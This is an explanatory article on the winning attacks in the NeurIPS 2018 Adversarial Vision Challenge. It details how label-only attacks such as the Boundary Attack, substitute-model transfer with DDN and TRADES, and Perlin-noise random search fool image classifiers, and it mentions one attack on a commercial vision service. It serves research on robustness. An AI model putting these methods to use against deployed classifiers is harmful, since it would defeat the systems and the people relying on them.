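# The winning attacks in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

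## What did the attack tracks ask for, and who came top?

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was a machine-learning competition that ran from July to November 2018 as part of the NeurIPS conference. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, EPFL and Pennsylvania State University organized it. Entrants submitted image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs, or attacks, which are programs that alter a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Classifiers had one track and attacks had two, and the organizers tested each side's submissions against the best of the other side's.

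### Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong label. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for the competition, gives the example of a little carefully chosen noise that changes a prediction from dog to banana.

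*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the challenge, an attack on a photograph of a European fire salamander. The classifiers chose among 200 classes. An untargeted attack on this photograph succeeds if the classifier returns any of the other 199 labels, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, in this case "sulphur butterfly". The targeted task is harder, because every solution to it also solves the untargeted task, but not the other way round. The gap is widest where the list of classes contains near-duplicates, because an untargeted attack then needs only a very small change to the image, such as one that moves the label from Egyptian cat to Persian cat.

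How an attacker finds the right alteration depends on what information the classifier gives. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, which show for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would make the classifier less likely to label the image "salamander". The attacker can then shift all the pixels at once in a useful direction. The challenge instead limited attacks to label-only access (also called "decision-based"), where an attack submitted an image and received just a class number from 0 to 199. Each such exchange is called a query. If a slightly altered salamander image is still labelled "salamander", the attacker doesn't learn whether the alteration brought it closer to being misclassified.

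One way around this is to use a substitute model, a classifier of the attacker's own. The attacker computes gradients on the substitute, makes an adversarial salamander for it, and submits that image to the target model, the classifier under attack. This often works because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others too, which is known as transfer. Defenders can make transfer less likely through adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples. The attacker can also search by trial and error without a substitute, using one query per guess.

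### The rules

The challenge used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection with 100,000 images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. The organizers' chapter, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), describes this as a compromise, because full ImageNet needs too much computing power for many entrants and the images in the smaller CIFAR-10 collection are often hard even for people to recognize. The organizers collected the test photos themselves and kept them secret until the end. Entrants got 500 others to practise on.

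An attack could make at most 1,000 queries per image, and the interface returned an error if it tried more. It also had to finish a batch of 10 images within 900 seconds on a K80 graphics processor, an average of 90 seconds per image. Target models could take up to 40 milliseconds to answer a query, so 1,000 queries to a slow model could use up 40 of those 90 seconds, leaving 50 for the attack's own computations, including any gradients on substitute models.

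Two restrictions on the target models helped the attackers. Models had to be deterministic, always returning the same label for the same image, so a defender could not obscure the decision boundary (the surface in image space where the label changes) by adding fresh noise to each answer. Models also had to be stateless, treating each image without regard to earlier ones. The organizers wanted to stop models from memorizing the clean photograph and recognizing altered versions of it later. This rule also prevented defenders from detecting that one customer had sent hundreds of nearly identical images, a defence that an online service might well use.

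In 2018 an attack could test an adversarial example on a model and try another if it failed. In the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at the same conference, attacks could not query the models at all. They relied on transfer, using generic adversarial examples meant to fool as many models as possible. The organizers considered that an easy situation for defenders, since resisting an attack tailored to one's own model is much harder.

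### How the organizers scored an attack

For each photograph *s* and each target model *m*, an attack *a* returned an altered photograph *ŝ*. The organizers measured the L2 distance between the two, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The attack score was the median of these distances over the set *S* of test images and the set *M*₅ of the five best defending models:

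AttackScore(*a*) = median { ‖*s* − *ŝ*ₐ(*s*, *m*)‖₂ : *s* ∈ *S*, *m* ∈ *M*₅ }

Lower scores are better. If an attack found no adversarial example, the organizers used the distance from the original photograph to a uniform grey image as its score, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*.

Scoring by the median favoured attacks that did very well on most cases over attacks that did passably on all of them. If an attack reaches distances of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.6 in five cases, its median is 1.8. If it instead fails on the two hardest cases, and the grey image lies at a distance of 25 in both, the median is still 1.8, although the mean rises from about 1.8 to 10.9. A third failure at the same distance raises the median to 25. In the final, each attack faced 2,500 cases, from 500 images and five models. An attack could have failed on every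 image against two models and still have had a score drawn from its successes, though from the worse end of them. If it had failed on every image against three models, its score would have been the distance to a grey image.

These distances are calculated on pixel values from 0 to 1, according to the notes to the organizers' software copied in Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, even though the models themselves received values from 0 to 255. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values (three per pixel), so a distance of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.014 per value, or not quite 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. A distance of 9.4 corresponds to about 22 steps, which is easy to see. This fits an example from Brunner and colleagues, an altered salamander image at a distance of 9.4 with a plainly visible butterfly in it. If that distance had been measured on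 a 0-to-255 scale, the typical change would be less than a tenth of a step per value, which is too small to see.

### Knockout rounds and the final

Entrants could submit up to five times a day in each track. The organizers tested each new attack against the current five best models on 200 validation images, and each new model against the five best attacks. To update the two top-five lists, they held two larger evaluations during the competition, each on 200 secret images.

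Brendel and colleagues estimated that testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images, with 1,000 queries each, would take 2 billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. They used a knockout instead. Every attack was first tested against every model on only 10 images, and the better half of each advanced. The next round used 20 images and again eliminated half. This continued until ten attacks and ten models remained, which were tested on the full set. The knockout reduced the computing time to at most 82 processor-days. The organizers acknowledge that ten images give only a very rough score, but a strong attack would have been eliminated in the first round only if it scored in the bottom half.

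The final followed the same pattern, and its last scoring used 500 secret images that no earlier round had used. (The chapter gives a total of 600 test images, which is too few for the rounds it describes.) Only entrants who open-sourced their code could take part in the final scoring.

### The Boundary Attack and the other baselines

Nobody had to start from nothing. The organizers supplied working attacks and models, and the most important of the attacks was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had introduced the year before. Most attacks begin at the original photograph and move away from it until the label changes. The Boundary Attack begins with an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. For the salamander it goes like this:

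1. **Choose a starting image.** In the untargeted case, the attack draws random pixels until the target model returns something other than "salamander". In the targeted case it takes a photograph that the model labels "sulphur butterfly".
2. **Step sideways.** The attack adds random noise, scaled to a small fraction δ of the current distance to the salamander. It then projects the result onto the sphere around the salamander photograph that passes through the current image. The image has changed but is no nearer and no further away.
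3. **Check the label.** If the model no longer returns "sulphur butterfly", the attack discards the step and draws new noise.
4. **Step inwards.** If the label has held, the attack moves the image a small fraction ε of the distance straight towards the salamander and checks again. If the label still holds, this is the new current image.

Repeating these steps moves the image along the decision boundary, always on the butterfly side, towards the point where the boundary comes close to the salamander. The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, δ is too large and the attack reduces it. The attack also reduces ε when too many inward steps fail, and it has converged once ε approaches zero.

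The Boundary Attack needs no gradients, scores or substitute model. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on standard ImageNet classifiers, it found perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but it needed many more queries. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, it used about 1,200,000 queries per image to converge, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations.

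The attack needs many queries because each one returns only a single label, and each sideways step goes in a random direction. In 12,288 dimensions, a random direction typically has less than 1% of its length along any particular useful direction. Each accepted step also makes little progress. Brunner and colleagues set the inward step to 0.2% of the distance in their later ImageNet tests. At that rate, getting from a distance of 25 down to 2 takes about 1,260 accepted steps, not counting rejected ones.

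An attacker who only wants a convincing image can stop long before the attack converges. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, a human could see no trace of the dog, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. The challenge allowed only a tenth as many queries. When Brunner and colleagues ran the plain Boundary Attack under the challenge's targeted rules, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 20.2, even though they started each run from the nearest available photograph of the target class. The salamander with the visible butterfly, at a distance of 9.4, was one of the attack's better results.

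For the untargeted track, the organizers also supplied two attacks that add noise (Gaussian noise in one, scattered black and white pixels in the other) and two transfer attacks, one taking a single gradient step and the other taking many. Both transfer attacks used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the substitute model. Targeted entrants received the Boundary Attack; an attack that blends a photograph of the target class into the original until the label flips; and the pointwise attack, which resets pixels to their original values for as long as the wrong label holds. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues had also promised targeted entrants an iterative transfer attack, but the later chapter doesn't list one.

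The three baseline models were an ordinary ResNet-18, the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a ResNet-18 with built-in noise that was frozen to keep the model deterministic. Entrants could download the weights of all three, so even a team that trained no models of its own had substitute models to use.

### The final standings

The untargeted track drew 96 participants and the targeted track 63, against 352 for the classifier track. Interest in attacks had hardly changed since 2017, when 91 teams entered the untargeted track and 65 the targeted one. The organizers announced the results on 9 November 2018, and the leading teams presented their methods at the conference on 7 December, according to the NeurIPS (2018) programme. The organizers' chapter lists the first three places in each track, and the research group TJUMM, whose members Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang entered as Degurechaff, reports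 the fourth.

| Team | Members | Affiliation | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR | Jérôme Rony, Luiz Gustavo Hafemann | LIVIA, ÉTS Montreal | 1st | 3rd |
| Petuum-CMU | Yaodong Yu, Hongyang Zhang, Susu Xu, Hongbao Zhang, Pengtao Xie, Eric P. Xing | Petuum Inc. and Carnegie Mellon University | 3rd | 1st |
| csy530216 | Shuyu Cheng, Yinpeng Dong | Tsinghua University | 2nd | outside the top four |
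| ttbrunner | Thomas Brunner, Frederik Diehl | fortiss, Munich | outside the top four | 2nd |
| Degurechaff | Yucheng Shi, Siyu Wang | TJUMM, China | 4th | 4th |

The two first-place teams, JeromeR and Petuum-CMU, relied mainly on substitute models. The runners-up, csy530216 and ttbrunner, built on the Boundary Attack's random search.

For the untargeted track, AIcrowd lists the top five scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, but it names every entrant as "Unknown User" and doesn't give the evaluation round. If these are the final scores, JeromeR beat csy530216 by only 0.039, and Petuum-CMU was third, 0.485 behind csy530216.

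## How did attacks built on substitute models take first place in both tracks?

The winners of both attack tracks computed their gradients on classifiers they trained themselves as substitutes for the target model. A substitute's gradient shows which way to change the pixels, but not how far, because the target model's decision boundary usually lies at a different distance from the photograph than the substitute's. JeromeR, first in the untargeted track, used its queries to measure that distance. Petuum-CMU, first in the targeted track, relied more on how it trained its substitutes.

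### JeromeR's search along 22 directions

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann used 11 substitute models. In the chapter by Brendel and colleagues, they write that their attack computed two alterations of the photograph on each substitute, one with the Fast Gradient Method and one with their own method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). The Fast Gradient Method takes a single step along the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model gets worse at predicting the correct label. DDN takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can follow a curved boundary. Rony and Hafemann's attack then rescaled every alteration to length 1, which gave it 22 directions in image space without assuming how far to move along any of them.

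For each direction *g*, the attack looked for the smallest distance *t* at which the target model mislabelled *x* + *tg*, where *x* is the photograph. It started with a small *t*, increased it exponentially until the label changed, and then narrowed the gap by bisection. Suppose the label changes from "salamander" at a distance of 1.3 in some direction, and the search starts at 0.1 and doubles each time. The model returns "salamander" at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and something else at 1.6. Seven halvings of the interval between 0.8 and 1.6 then locate the boundary to within about 0.006, for a total of 12 queries. At this rate, the 22 directions use 264 of the 1,000 queries and leave 736.

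The attack kept the nearest misclassified image and refined it with a Boundary Attack. If half the sideways steps fail, 736 queries allow about 490 of them. A Boundary Attack started from random pixels would be far from converging after so few steps, but this one started from the best of 22 attempts. The refinement also used only the target model's labels, so it could correct errors shared by all 11 substitutes. A substitute that gave a misleading direction only wasted some queries.

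### How DDN finds a direction

JeromeR had to run its gradient attack on 11 models for every photograph, so the attack had to be fast. The strongest method for small L2 distances at the time was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the altered image *x̃* that minimizes

‖*x̃* − *x*‖₂² + *C* · *f*(*x̃*)

In the untargeted case, *f* measures how far the correct label's score is ahead of the highest wrong label's. The constant *C* sets the weight given to producing a wrong label relative to keeping the distance small. If *C* is too small, the attack settles on an image that the model still labels correctly, and if it is too large, the attack adds more noise than it needs. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best *C* for images of handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵,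 a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed a higher value than ordinary ones, and JeromeR's substitutes included both kinds. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore repeats the whole optimization for different values of *C*. In the tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, it did this nine times, with up to 10,000 steps each time.

DDN has no such constant, because it never adds the two goals together. It stores the direction of the alteration (δ) and its size (ε) separately and updates both at every step:

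δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + α · ∇*J* / ‖∇*J*‖₂

εₖ = (1 − γ) · εₖ₋₁ if the current image is adversarial, otherwise (1 + γ) · εₖ₋₁

*x̃*ₖ = *x* + εₖ · δₖ / ‖δₖ‖₂

The first line moves the alteration by a fixed length α along the gradient of the loss *J*. Dividing by the gradient's length matters because the gradient changes size with the loss. A model often classifies the original photograph with near certainty, so the loss starts close to zero and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The second line depends only on whether the label is wrong. The third places the new image at distance ε from the photograph. For a targeted attack, DDN uses the loss for the target label and moves against the gradient.

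Rony and colleagues started with ε = 1 and set γ to 0.05. While the substitute still labels the image "salamander", the distance grows by 5% at each step, to 1.05, then 1.1025. When the label changes, the distance shrinks by 5%. At the point where the boundary is closest to the photograph, the gradient points straight outwards, so the direction stops changing and the image alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply the distance by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps reduces it by a quarter of a percent. DDN returns the closest adversarial image it found.

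On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN with 100 steps took less than 10 minutes and reached a mean distance of 0.38, with a success rate of 99.6%. The Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and reached 0.47. At those speeds, 11 runs on one photograph take about 6.5 seconds with DDN and 23 minutes with Carlini–Wagner, while the challenge allowed an average of 90 seconds. (The comparison is rough, since the challenge had smaller images and older processors.)

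DeepFool, the fast white-box attack that Brendel and colleagues had compared with the Boundary Attack, did better than DDN on this ImageNet model, with a median of 0.27 against 0.32. DDN did better on adversarially trained models. Against one such classifier for CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues measured a median of 0.59 for DDN and 0.96 for DeepFool. The second comparison mattered more for a team that wanted to use adversarially trained substitutes.

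### Which substitutes to use

Five of JeromeR's substitutes were ordinary classifiers: four ResNets of different depths and a DenseNet-161. The other six were adversarially trained. Four of these trained on examples from DDN, which finds an adversarial example close to the current boundary at each training step. The model learns to label that example correctly, which pushes the boundary away from the photograph. The last two used ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other models.

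Rony and Hafemann found that attacks transferred better from the adversarially trained substitutes. They illustrate this with a plot of a two-dimensional slice through image space around one photograph, coloured by the label the target model gives each point. The target is an adversarially trained DenseNet-161, and one axis of the slice follows the gradient of a substitute ResNet-101. The gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 reaches the target's boundary at a much smaller distance than that of an ordinary one. The plot covers only one photograph and one pair of architectures, and the chapter gives no averages over many images and no score for the attack without its ordinary substitutes.

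A likely explanation is that ordinary classifiers react to faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore. An ordinary substitute's gradient then points towards changes that have little effect on a robust target. Most of the targets that counted towards the attack score were probably robust, because the score used only the five best defending models and the top three teams in the classifier track all used adversarial training.

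### Why the method often failed on targeted attacks

JeromeR's attack worked very well in the untargeted track, but in many cases it found no adversarial example in the targeted one. Its straight-line search helps to explain the difference. If the search goes far enough in almost any direction, the salamander breaks up into noise and the model returns another label. An untargeted search can end at any of the 199 wrong labels, but a targeted search succeeds only if the line passes through the region that the target model labels "sulphur butterfly". If the line misses that region, going further doesn't help, because the pixels eventually reach pure black or white.

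In these cases, the final submission returned a training photograph of the target class. This probably helped little, because the penalty for failing was the distance to a grey image, and two unrelated photographs usually differ more from each other than either does from plain grey. Scoring by the median protected the team more. JeromeR still came third, which suggests that its attack failed in fewer than half of all cases.

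### Petuum-CMU's substitutes and TRADES

Petuum-CMU trained its substitutes with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that the team had developed and also used for its winning defence. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give the objective as

min over *f* of E[ *L*(*f*(*X*), *Y*) + max over *X′* in *B*(*X*, ε) of *L*(*f*(*X*), *f*(*X′*)) / λ ]

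Here *X* is a photograph, *Y* its correct label, *f*(*X*) the model's output and *B*(*X*, ε) the set of all images within a distance ε of *X*. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model labels unaltered photographs correctly. The second term, which doesn't use the correct label, penalizes the largest difference between *f*(*X*) and the model's output for any image in *B*(*X*, ε). This keeps the output steady around each photograph, which pushes the decision boundary away from it.

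In practice, training finds *X′* by gradient steps. It first adds a tiny amount of random noise to the photograph, because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the photograph itself. It then moves the image several steps in the direction that increases the difference, keeping it within ε of the photograph, and updates the model on both terms.

The constant λ sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a white-box attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Petuum-CMU reports in the organizers' chapter that both kinds of accuracy matter in a substitute and that balancing them can improve transfer.

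Zhang and colleagues also measured how well adversarial examples transfer from different substitutes, which quantifies the effect in JeromeR's plot. They attacked two robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with TRADES and one with an earlier form of adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Each attack took 20 gradient steps on a substitute and could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how often the target still returned the correct label.

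| Target model | No attack | Ordinary substitute | Adversarially trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 85.5% | 84.4% | 66.0% (TRADES) |
| TRADES | 88.6% | 87.6% | 70.1% (Madry) |

Adversarial examples from an ordinary substitute lowered each target's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Those from an adversarially trained substitute lowered it by 18 to 20 points, with the same limit on the size of the change. This is much better evidence than a single plot, but both targets were themselves adversarially trained, so it doesn't show which substitute works better against an ordinary target. JeromeR covered that case by keeping five ordinary substitutes.

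### Petuum-CMU's attack

Petuum-CMU used a single ResNet-34 as its substitute in the untargeted track. For the targeted track, it trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 independently and averaged their logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the 200 labels. An alteration then has to raise the average score for "sulphur butterfly", so exploiting a weakness in only one model helps less. JeromeR used its substitutes one at a time and kept whichever did best. That suits an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. Averaging may suit targeted attacks better, though neither team published a test of this.

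The attack ran three gradient methods and kept the successful result with the smallest L2 distance:

- The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of this kind and stays within a set distance of the photograph.
- DeepFool estimates where the boundary would be if the model were linear, moves there, and estimates again.

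The team's reason for combining them was that a target model can have different weaknesses for different classes of image.

The team's gradient methods were not closely fitted to the challenge's scoring, which used L2 distance. The team set projected gradient descent and DeepFool to minimize the largest change to any single pixel value. Such attacks tend to alter every pixel a little, and these small changes add up. A change of 0.02 in all 12,288 values gives an L2 distance of 2.2. DeepFool was also designed for untargeted attacks, according to Rony and colleagues, and Petuum-CMU doesn't explain how it used the method in the targeted track. The substitutes therefore probably contributed more to the win than the gradient methods did. In the notes to their released code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues also attribute first place in the targeted track to transfer from a TRADES-trained model.

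The published pseudocode runs all three methods on the substitute alone and then checks which of the finished images fool the target. It doesn't search for the target's boundary or walk along it. Taken literally, this procedure needs only three of the 1,000 queries. It would be surprising if so little feedback had been enough to win, because an image that only just fools the substitute often won't fool the target.

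The actual program may have used more queries. Petuum-CMU took its three methods from Foolbox, a library of adversarial attacks. Foolbox can combine a black-box model's predictions with a substitute's gradients, so that an attack checks the target as it runs and can continue until the target's label changes. With the default settings in Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the Fast Gradient Sign Method tries up to 1,000 step sizes, projected gradient descent takes 40 steps in each of 20 rounds of binary search, and DeepFool takes up to 100 steps. Together they could use 1,900 queries, nearly twice the limit. If the team used the target's labels this way, it must have lowered some of these settings or relied on the attacks stopping early. The organizers' chapter doesn't give the settings.

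### Degurechaff and Curls & Whey

Degurechaff, fourth in both tracks, also used substitute models. When the results came out, TJUMM described the entry only as an iterative attack with better transfer, followed by a method for removing unnecessary noise. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019), by the two team members and a colleague, later presented an attack with the same two parts and tested it on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

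Ordinary transfer attacks always move in the direction that increases the substitute's loss. The Curls part of this attack first decreases the loss, which raises the substitute's score for "salamander", and only then increases it. Starting the increase from a different point may lead the path to cross the target's boundary closer to the original photograph. The attack also follows a second path that increases the loss from the start, and keeps the better result. It then runs a binary search between that result and the photograph to bring the image closer to the original.

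The Whey part removes unnecessary noise. It groups the changed pixel values by the size of the change, halves the changes in one group at a time, starting with the largest, and undoes any step that restores the correct label. It then repeatedly resets about 1% of the values, chosen at random, to their originals, again keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

The published attack can't be quite the same as the challenge entry. Curls turns uphill when the target model's loss starts to rise, and computing that loss requires the target's scores, but the challenge revealed only a label. Degurechaff must have used some other rule to decide when to turn, or left this step out.

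It may not have lost much by doing so. Shi and colleagues added the parts of their attack one at a time, using Inception-ResNet v2 as the substitute and Inception v3 as the target. Curls alone reached a median distance of 1.31, hardly better than the 1.33 of a standard iterative attack, although by the paper's formula it needed 80 queries instead of 200. Adding the binary search lowered the median to 1.11, halving the groups lowered it to 0.94, and the random removal to 0.84. These three steps need only labels, so they would have been possible in the challenge.

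With a ResNet-18 substitute and 200 queries per image, the full attack reached a median of 1.19 against an ordinary Inception v3, compared with 1.97 for the standard iterative attack. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the medians were 2.06 and 2.88. Shi and colleagues didn't try an adversarially trained substitute in that test.

Shi and colleagues added a better starting direction for targeted attacks. Their attack takes a photograph that the target model already labels "sulphur butterfly" and blends it with the salamander, using binary search to find the mixture with the least butterfly that still gets that label. The substitute's gradient at this mixture then sets the first step away from the salamander. With the same ResNet-18 and the ordinary Inception v3, this gave a median distance of 9.3, compared with 24.8 for blending alone and 31.3 for the Boundary Attack. The standard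 iterative attack, which starts from the salamander without the added direction, gave 81.2, which they interpret as almost never succeeding. JeromeR's targeted attack had also started from the original photograph without such a direction.

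## How did random search along the decision boundary take second place in both tracks?

The runners-up, ttbrunner in the targeted track and csy530216 in the untargeted one, kept the Boundary Attack's random walk but changed how it picks its sideways steps. The original attack treats all directions alike, so little of each step goes in a useful direction. Both teams favoured directions that were more likely to work. Neither trained substitute models, because the organizers' free ones were good enough.

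### Low-frequency noise

In the chapter by Brendel and colleagues, Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl describe their entry as a random search with prior beliefs about where adversarial examples lie. Their biased Boundary Attack differs from the original only in the distribution from which it draws its sideways steps.

The original attack draws a separate random number for every pixel value, so its noise looks like television static. Brunner and Diehl used Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics programmers use for clouds and terrain. Perlin noise interpolates between random gradients on a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. The team set the frequency to 5, which probably means five grid cells across the image, each about 13 pixels wide.

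They chose smooth noise because the winners of the 2017 competition had used denoisers and random transformations, which filter out fine detail. If a defence replaces every pixel with the average of a 4×4 block, for example, static mostly cancels out over the 16 pixels, and its typical size falls to a quarter. But a pattern that rises and falls over 13 pixels gets through almost unchanged.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Brunner and colleagues learned from other entrants that the winning models of 2018 mostly didn't use denoisers. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), which appeared while the competition was running, made a similar change to the Boundary Attack and gives another reason. Adversarial directions are denser among smooth patterns, so the attack wastes fewer queries on sideways steps that fail.

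Smooth patterns also leave fewer dimensions to search, which alone could explain the gain. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested this by restricting perturbations to different frequency bands, and found that low frequencies helped beyond shrinking the search space. The ImageNet defences it tested were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models.

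### Mixing in a substitute's gradient

The second bias uses a substitute model. At each step, the attack computes the substitute's gradient for the label "sulphur butterfly" at the current image. It removes the part that points towards or away from the salamander photograph, which leaves a direction *g* in the same plane as the sideways steps. It then mixes *g* with a random sideways direction *r*:

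*d* = (1 − *w*) · *r* + *w* · *g*

If *w* is 0, the attack doesn't use the substitute. If *w* is 1, every sideways step follows the substitute's gradient with no randomness, which makes the attack close to an ordinary transfer attack. When a step fails on the target model, the attack can then only try a shorter one in the same direction. Brunner and Diehl set *w* to 0.5.

In a space with so many dimensions, *r* and *g* are nearly at right angles. If both have length 1, an equal mix has about 71% of its length along each. Suppose the substitute is poor, and only 10% of its gradient's length lies along the direction that would help. The mixed step then has about 7% of its length in that direction, compared with about 0.9% for a purely random step. If the gradient doesn't help at all, the mixed step's share falls to about 0.6%, so the attack slows down but still makes progress. A direct transfer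 attack with the same substitute would fail because it uses only the gradient.

The walk also suits the targeted task, because it always has a valid adversarial example to return, while JeromeR's straight-line search often found none.

### How much each bias helped in the challenge

Brunner and colleagues measured their attacks during the competition on 200 secret images and the current top-five models, with 1,000 queries per image.

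| Attack | Sideways steps or guesses | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Boundary Attack | ordinary noise | 20.2 |
| Targeted Boundary Attack | Perlin noise | 15.1 |
| Targeted Boundary Attack | Perlin noise and substitute gradients | 9.5 |
| Untargeted random guessing | ordinary noise | 11.15 |
| Untargeted random guessing | Perlin noise | 4.28 |

Perlin noise reduced the targeted median by 25%, and the gradients reduced it by another 37%. For the salamander, the distance fell from 9.4 to 7.5 and then to 4.4, where the butterfly is almost invisible. Most results were worse than this, as the median was 9.5, and the alteration was still easy to see in roughly half of all cases.

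The random-guessing attack tests the noise more cleanly because it uses no substitute model and doesn't walk along the boundary. It picks random points at a fixed distance from the photograph and reduces the distance by binary search whenever the target model returns a wrong label. Switching to Perlin noise cut the median by more than 60%. Brunner and Diehl intended this as a dummy submission, but it was good enough for a top-ten place in the untargeted track. Its score was still far from the best on AIcrowd's leaderboard for that track, which is 1.600.

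None of these medians is a final score, since the final used 500 new images. The organizers updated the top five models twice during the competition. If the runs faced different models, that could explain part of the improvement.

### Later tests on ImageNet

Brunner and colleagues later tested a third bias, a regional mask, which they hadn't had time to build for the challenge. The mask scales the noise at each pixel by how much the current image differs from the original there. Where the two images match, the attack changes little, because any change would only move the current image further from the original.

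Brunner and colleagues also changed the step sizes to 5% of the current distance sideways and 0.2% inwards, instead of the 1% suggested for both in the original code. The original attack adapts its steps to recent success rates, which they found too noisy to be useful below 15,000 queries. Their version shrinks both steps after each failure and restores them after a success or 50 failures in a row. They note that this wastes queries beyond about 10,000.

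The table gives the L2 distances for three of their targeted examples after 15,000 steps. (The images are larger than in the challenge, so the distances aren't comparable.)

| Biases | Snowplow to retriever | Goose to lipstick | Cello to black stork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.10 | 42.36 | 47.36 |
| Gradient | 21.73 | 40.51 | 57.74 |
| Mask | 13.19 | 42.69 | 40.10 |
| Mask and gradient | 12.40 | 41.69 | 41.84 |
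| Perlin | 20.40 | 34.92 | 12.20 |
| Perlin and gradient | 17.89 | 35.19 | 11.46 |
| Perlin and mask | 8.79 | 12.37 | 8.56 |
| All three | 8.28 | 10.54 | 5.90 |

The mask worked well on the snowplow, where the starting photograph had a similar background. On the goose it did nothing by itself, but together with Perlin noise it cut the distance to less than a third. The gradient alone made the result on the cello worse, so a bad substitute can harm the attack when nothing else guides the search. Combining all three biases gave the best result each time, but these are three hand-picked examples, not averages.

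How much the gradient helped seems to depend on the substitute. Brunner and colleagues found that it helped much less on ImageNet, where they used a simpler substitute, than in the challenge. They suspect the difference is due to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their challenge entry, which would agree with JeromeR's finding that adversarially trained substitutes transfer better. The two tests also used different images and target models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

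They also tried the attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, and produced convincing adversarial examples with a few hundred queries.

### A weak model as a substitute

For the challenge, ttbrunner combined two of the organizers' baseline models, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. csy530216 used the same ResNet-50 to find its starting images. The ResNet-50 had been trained with a form of adversarial training, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), that penalizes a model when its logits for a photograph differ from those for an adversarial version of it.

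The method turned out to be much weaker than its inventors had reported. They had claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for Madry and colleagues' earlier adversarial training. In the month the competition opened, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that a standard attack reduced a released model's accuracy to 0.6% when run for up to 1,000 steps, instead of the 20 used in the original evaluation. The inventors accepted the result but replied that their own figures came from other, unreleased models.

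Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then tested the ResNet-50 that the inventors of logit pairing had released for Tiny ImageNet. This model is very likely the challenge's baseline. Its accuracy was 31.8% under a 10-step attack, but only 3.6% under the best of 100 attacks with 400 steps each, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary model. Both groups found that logit pairing can make the loss surface bumpy, so an attack that follows the gradient makes slow progress or gets stuck.

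A substitute doesn't need to be robust, though, as long as its gradients also work on the target model. A single gradient can mislead on a bumpy surface, but ttbrunner's attack computed a new one at every step and mixed it with noise, so one bad gradient did little harm. csy530216 needed the substitute only once per photograph.

### csy530216's evolutionary attack

Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong first made an adversarial example on the ResNet-50 and transferred it to the target model. This started their random search much closer to the clean image than random pixels would have. From there, their attack searched a far smaller space than the original Boundary Attack did.

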